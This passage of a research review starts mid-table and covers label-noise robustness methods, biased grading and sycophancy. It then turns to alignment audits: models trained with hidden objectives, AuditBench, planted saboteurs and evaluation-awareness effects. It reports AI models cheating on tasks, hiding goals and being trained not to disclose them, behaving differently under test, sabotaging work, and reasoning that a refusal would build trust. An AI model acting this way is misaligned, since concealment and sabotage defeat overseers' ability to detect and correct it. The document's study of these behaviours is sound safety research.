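| 0% | 68.7% | 84.6% | 82.8% |
| 10% | 64.8% | 56.5% | 84.2% |
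| 20% | 64.9% | 6.0% | 83.2% |
| 30% | 62.9% | 2.7% | 81.8% |

With 30% of labels flipped, Just Train Twice had an average accuracy of 10.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The second model had apparently learned to give the opposite of the right answer.

Suppose, in the flattery example, that Just Train Twice counts each error 100 times, as it did on Waterbirds. The 19 careless marks then count as 1,900, against 931 correct marks on similar answers, so a model that can't memorise individual answers would do best by getting ordinary cases wrong. To avoid this, the weight on each error must stay below 49. But if graders favour truth in only 10% of conflicts, the weight must also exceed 9, or the 45 marks that reward flattery will outweigh the 5 that reward truth. If graders favour truth in only one conflict out of 50, the weight must exceed 49, so no weight satisfies both conditions.

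Oh and colleagues' own method, in the last column, avoids the problem by selecting examples on which the reference model is uncertain. They train that model in a way that discourages it from memorising wrong labels or becoming overconfident, so an image's own label has little influence on whether the method selects it. For a simplified model, they prove that examples with a high loss are more likely than others to have wrong labels, but the most uncertain examples are not.

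Systematic mistakes, however, are harder to handle than random ones. If graders always favour flattery when it conflicts with truth, their marks in those cases are consistent, and a model has no reason to be uncertain about them. It would have more reason to be uncertain about the ordinary answers, where 2% of the marks are wrong.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* comes closer to biased grading by flipping labels only in the rare groups. A waterbird on land then gets the label "landbird", which is also what the background suggests. The paper tested a method from *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024), which corrects each label using the labels of similar examples. On Waterbirds, the method's worst-group accuracy was 88.1% when 10% of the rare groups' labels were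 flipped, but 7.5% when 60% were. This makes sense, because once most waterbirds on land have the wrong label, the similar examples used to correct a label will mostly be wrong too.

The paper's own method still reached 78.3% at 60%. It weights each training image by how closely it resembles trusted images from the rare group in its labelled class. If a landbird on land is mislabelled "waterbird", it gets little weight because it doesn't look much like the trusted waterbirds on land. But someone has to supply those trusted images, with correct outcome and group labels.

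### Group labels hidden in the validation data

Even methods that use no group labels in training also rely on trusted labels in the validation set. When Liu and colleagues tuned Just Train Twice without these labels, it did worse on Waterbirds than ordinary training. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) cites a similar drop of 10% to 25% in worst-group accuracy when researchers stop training at the highest average validation accuracy.

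Comparisons between methods can obscure their use of group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) says plainly that all the methods it compares use group information to choose the final model, including those designed to work without it. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) reports that its own method needs no group labels for training or model selection and does about as well as methods that use them. But its results table marks Just Train Twice as using no validation group labels, while listing the 86.7% on Waterbirds that Liu and colleagues reached by tuning with those labels.

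Tuning strongly affects results. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) selects its settings using inferred groups, and the best and worst settings differed by about 10 points on Waterbirds, 16 on CelebA and 25 on a third dataset. In *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023), every method tested improved as more group labels became available for tuning.

Inferred groups can replace the group labels here, but not the outcome labels. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) sorts validation examples by their correct answer and by the answer of a deliberately biased model. With two possible answers, this makes four groups, and the score is the average of their accuracies. Half the score therefore comes from examples that the biased model gets wrong, however few there are.

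In the flattery example, this helps a lot when graders are only partly biased. If they favour truth in 10% of conflicts, a model that follows flattery matches 97.6% of their marks and a truthful one only 93.6%, so ordinary accuracy would select the flatterer. The balanced score, assuming the errors are similar for both marks, would select the truthful model:

| Conflicts in which graders favour truth | Balanced score, truthful model | Balanced score, flattering model |
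|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 50% |
| 10% | 58% | 50% |
| 0% | 47% | 50% |

When graders never favour truth in a conflict, this score selects the flattering model too.

### Whether a few correct labels are enough

One response is that developers don't need thousands of reliable labels. Just Train Twice needed only 119 labelled validation images to do well on Waterbirds, and DivDis normally uses 16 labels from a person. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) used a small, carefully labelled set to decide how to weight the remaining examples. Even with up to 40% of the remaining labels flipped, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, because nearly all the mislabelled examples from rare groups got a weight close to zero. On this view, developers should focus their grading on a few hard cases and tolerate mistakes elsewhere.

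To train on high-regret situations, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume "access to a reliable reward signal in favor of the true goal" where the proxy and the goal conflict. They compare this to Liu and colleagues' assumption about labels, and concede that designers may specify rewards wrongly in such unusual situations. They suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain there, which would bring their approach closer to keeping several hypotheses.

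Sceptics reply that an advanced system's conflict cases may be the ones people are least able to grade. One example is a vault whose measurements all wrongly show a diamond inside. Others could be a long proof with a subtle gap or a plan with distant side effects. Paying for 16 labels is easy, but they don't help if the grader gets them all wrong.

Whether outcome labels can be trusted depends largely on the proxy. Length and formatting have little to do with whether an arithmetic answer is correct, so a careful person can ignore them and a few labels should be enough. Flattery is harder because it influences the graders themselves. If the proxy is "say what the grader would approve of", it conflicts with truth only where the grader is wrong. By definition, the original graders would judge all of these cases wrongly, so more labels of the same quality would not help. Developers would need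 graders with more time, more expertise or better tools than those who supplied the training data.

Developers could also build conflict cases from questions with known answers, as Fein and colleagues did when they added wrong suggestions to prompts. This takes little effort once someone suspects sycophancy, but for a proxy nobody suspects, developers would first have to find the cases. A model that learns to be truthful on questions people can check might also still say whatever pleases them on the rest.

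### An experiment with hidden answers

The noise experiments can't settle this dispute, because researchers chose which labels to flip. A better test would use real graders and tasks with answers that a computer can check but the graders can't see, such as programming problems with hidden tests or mathematics problems with machine-checkable solutions.

Graders would first quickly mark many answers, and researchers would train a model on those marks. A group-inference method would then pick out, say, 200 suspicious answers. Researchers would train three copies of the model further on these 200, one with the original quick marks, one with marks from careful graders who have hours and good tools, and one with the computer's correct marks. They would then compare how often each copy gives a true answer on new questions where truth and the quick graders' approval conflict. They should include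 questions that even the careful graders can't judge reliably, to see whether truthfulness carries over to them.

If the careful marks work nearly as well as the correct ones, a small budget for good grading is enough. If even the correct marks help little, the problem is how the method chose the 200 answers or how the model generalises from them, and better grading alone would not fix it. Repeating the experiment with stronger models and the same graders would test the sceptics' main claim, which implies that the gap between careful and correct marks will widen.

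## Whether behaviour still reveals the goal in systems that can conceal it

Even perfect grading helps only if a system does something wrong during the test. An image classifier can't distinguish test photographs from any others, so if it relies on the background, it will mislabel a given picture of a gull in a forest whether or not it is being tested. A more advanced system may detect the test and behave differently.

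An AI system may behave well for the wrong reason. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) compares this to a corporate spy who does the job well while pursuing a secret agenda. The CoinRun agent also earned full reward in training for the wrong reason, but moving the coin was enough to expose it. A system that can conceal its goal may take the intended action even in a conflict case, so the case may reveal nothing.

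### Behaviour that changes under test

Telling a model that it is being tested can change how often it cheats. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a forum post by peralice, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task built to tempt it. It cheated in 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from one task and one added sentence, which the author picked as the most telling of the changes tried in an earlier post. But if the figures are right, a method that collects errors would get about 7 examples of cheating from 100 runs with that sentence, instead of 34 without it. If a model recognised the test without being told, researchers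 would see only the lower figure.

Behaviour can also look worse under test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured moved its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. A gap between tests and real use therefore doesn't prove concealment, since the model may have misjudged what the test was for.

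Concealment removes real conflict cases from an error set, and misjudged tests add errors that would not occur in use. Training on high-regret situations has a similar weakness, because the adversary can only choose among situations it can generate. If a system can distinguish those from real use, training could bring its regret close to zero in all of them without changing its behaviour elsewhere. Comparing agents' actions, as Hodoscope does, would find nothing if every recorded action were acceptable.

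If a system conceals a proxy goal in tests, investigators need either inputs that bring the proxy out or evidence from inside the model. The reasoning behind Sohoni and colleagues' clustering method implies that a model that behaves differently in tests must represent something that distinguishes tests from real use, which gives some reason to expect internal evidence. But investigators still have to find that difference among the model's other representations and work out what it means.

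Developers already look for inputs of this kind. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing alongside fixed evaluations and monitoring, and describes the limits of each. In an *alignment audit*, investigators check whether a model has undesired goals or behaviours that they have not been told about. To test how well audits work, researchers need models whose hidden goals they already know.

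### A model trained to please reward models

Marks and colleagues built such a model from Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wanted it to do whatever it had learned would score highly with reward models, even when users would not want it to.

The researchers began by inventing 52 biases for reward models, such as preferring recipes with chocolate, whatever the dish, and giving lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model on generated documents, such as paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs, that described these biases as real and often cited a fictional Oxford study. After this training, the model had information about the biases but did not yet act on them.

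Next, they trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model. They removed examples in which any of the other five could have applied. Two goals fitted this training equally well: "do these 47 things" and "do whatever reward models rate highly". Testing the model on the five held-out biases could distinguish these goals, much as a level with the coin in the middle distinguishes "move right" from "get the coin". After training, the model exploited the held-out biases far more often than before, although training had never rewarded it for doing so.

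In a second test, the researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered bias, and asked about a different article. They calculated

score = (how often the model acts on a bias of reward models) − (how often it acts on the same kind of bias in others)

where the others included mathematicians and academic reviewers. Subtracting the second figure rules out the possibility that the model had just become more suggestible. The score was near zero before the model learned to exploit any biases, and rose as that training went on. When the researchers left out the documents, the model showed much less of this behaviour, so the information in them seems to have been what tied the separate habits together.

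The model sometimes admitted to its goal when asked, so the researchers also trained it not to.

### The auditing game

Four teams who knew nothing about this training then investigated the model. Their main task was to explain why it ended poems with verses about the poem itself, one of the five held-out biases, and to list other behaviours with the same cause. To succeed, a team had to attribute the behaviour to biases in reward models and identify more than 90% of those biases.

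Three teams received the model's weights (its internal settings) and samples of its training data. The largest sample had 4.5 million sequences of text, about 450 of which (0.01%) came from the invented documents. Two of the three teams could also use *sparse autoencoders*, tools that split a model's internal activity into many separate features. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its responses.

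| Team | Access | What led to the goal | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | An internal feature that was active on the invented documents | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | A list of odd behaviours, then a similar feature | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data | Keywords from the model's responses, then a search of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts and responses only | Did not find it | Over 70 |

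The successful teams all found the goal by finding the documents that described it. Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through almost 200 of the features that became active. Team 3 wrote the first words of the model's responses, which got it to mention reward models and the Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for those terms when it came across the documents through a made-up name that the invented texts tended to reuse.

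Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It noticed many oddities, but without the data it couldn't rule out that developers had trained each one in directly. Marks and colleagues are confident that the task was possible without the data, because the model would describe the Oxford study to anyone who knew to ask about it.

Team 1's quick success may be weaker evidence for looking inside models than it seems. Marks and colleagues later ran an ordinary search of the training data, using the same sentence as the query, and one of the invented documents was the 20th closest match. That search didn't use the audited model, so the feature may have done little more than match texts on a similar subject.

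Other tests gave better evidence. When the model put chocolate in a recipe, searching for similar text did not find the documents, but some of the features active at that moment concerned biases in reward models. Strengthening or weakening such features also changed how likely the model was to show the behaviour, though often in the opposite direction from what was expected. Internal evidence therefore seems able to connect a behaviour to its cause even when the two look nothing alike. However, the researchers could recognise the right feature because they already knew the answer.

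Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and released the result. Their model also exploited held-out biases. Two ways of prompting the original auditing-game model outside its usual role as an assistant had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, but they revealed almost nothing in the replication. One internal feature was still active when the model exploited a bias, whether by adding needless decimal places or by recommending films, and it was also active on the invented documents. But in the original Llama model the same feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text, so an auditor might have overlooked it. The researchers didn't run an auditing game to test this.

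### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

One model and four teams are too few to compare methods. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, appear only in particular settings. The researchers trained four models for each behaviour, teaching it through either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it, and using either weaker or stronger training against disclosing it.

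A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, conducted the audits. It questioned a model at length, then submitted ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. With each set of tools, it made 16 attempts at each model, or 896 in total.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many varied pieces of plain text, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format. This method can be very effective when the right input is hard to think of. A related tool had the audited model write messages from imaginary users, many of whom claimed to work for Anthropic. The investigator followed up on these claims and found the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models with weaker training against disclosure.

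Results depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against disclosure, but 22.2% for models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. In the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse. This is worrying because a proxy goal is more likely to come from rewarded behaviour than from documents that describe it.

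Tools that examined the model's internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group, but lowered it by three to four percentage points with the stronger training against disclosure. One reason is that the investigator often failed to use good evidence. In one model, which wrote code to pass specific tests instead of solving the problem, a sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. In other cases, the tools misled the investigator. When the researchers altered models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often reported faults they didn't have, and overall success fell to 22.3%.

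Haiku 4.5 is a small model by late-2026 standards, so a stronger investigator would probably find more. But the scoring was generous, since a developer with ten guesses about a real model would not know which one was right, or whether any was. Every model in AuditBench also had a hidden behaviour, so the results are little help in estimating how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none.

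### Finding open saboteurs among harmless models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. They also included two harmless versions without this training. An automated agent tested all five using about 700 starting instructions, which produced some 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

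The auditor classified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur a probability of sabotage above 97% and each harmless model one below 50%. The automated agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had correctly flagged almost every individual act of sabotage, but this evidence was lost when it combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The auditor found most of the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

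The Waterbirds classifier's overall accuracy similarly obscured its errors on waterbirds on land. A behaviour that appears in 1% of 2,100 transcripts gives auditors about 21 examples to read but hardly changes the average. The lesson about small groups therefore applies well to audits, at least when the system does not try to hide. The test was harder than a normal audit in one respect, because even the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Average scores alone would have distinguished all three saboteurs from a released model.

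In one transcript, a supposed employee pressed a saboteur to release an AI model without permission. In its written reasoning, the saboteur considered whether the request was a test and noted that refusing would build trust. It then refused. The reasoning revealed its goal. The auditor might have missed that goal by looking only at the saboteur's actions, because the refusal alone would have looked like good behaviour.

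Auditors may not be able to rely on such evidence for long. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports, from tests at the UK AI Security Institute, that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Planted goals and learned ones

The teams in the auditing game found a goal that nobody had described to them, which is close to what finding an unforeseen proxy would require. But the people who planted the goal knew what it was and had written it down in the training data. Marks and colleagues note that a real model's goals probably arise from a mixture of training influences and may never be stated anywhere. The key step for all three successful teams, finding the goal in the training data, would then be impossible. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that AuditBench's behaviours may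 also be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

Planted goals are not always easier to find than learned ones. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) studied how the training that plants a behaviour affects how well tools can find it. They took 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule for decisions such as when to buy a car. The training had damaged the models' general abilities, and their written reasoning no longer resembled that of the original model. Wang and colleagues planted the same rules again by a gentler method. A simple tool for reading internal activity improved most at finding the rule in the cases where general ability recovered most. In another set of models, training on documents left traces of the planted behaviour in the models' internal activity, which could make a tool look better than it is.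 A tool's success rate on planted goals may therefore be higher or lower than its success rate on learned ones.

The grader gap that Højmark and colleagues measured in OpenAI's o3 is similar to the planted goal of pleasing reward models, but o3 learned it without anyone intending it. The researchers still had to suspect that the model was responding to graders before they could write documents about what graders reward. By contrast, nobody suspected the copied code in Commit0, but the agents left it in plain view.

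| Case | Arose without being planted | Unknown to the investigators | Trained not to disclose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasing reward models | No | Yes | Yes |
| AuditBench | No | Yes | Yes |
| Open saboteurs | No | No | No |
| Grader approval in o3 | Yes | No | No |
| Copied code in Commit0 | Yes | Yes | No |

No case in the table involves a system that conceals a learned goal from investigators who don't already know what it is. Closer access during training may help, because a proxy could be easier to see while it is forming. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for attempts to subvert oversight during training, in evaluations and in internal use.

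In a more realistic auditing game, the organisers would plant a flaw in the reward and let training determine what goal the model learns. The Gradient Fingerprint experiments did this on a small scale with answers hidden in mathematics problems. The game should also include models trained without the flaw, so that false accusations count against the auditors.

Nobody would then know the true goal in advance, but the organisers could judge an audit by its predictions. If a team concluded that a model was trying to please reward models, they could invent a new reward-model bias, describe it to the model and see whether its behaviour changed, as Marks and colleagues did with their news articles. A correct prediction about a situation unlike those in training would be good evidence for the team's answer. A failed prediction would be harder to interpret, because the team might be wrong or the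 model might have recognised the test.
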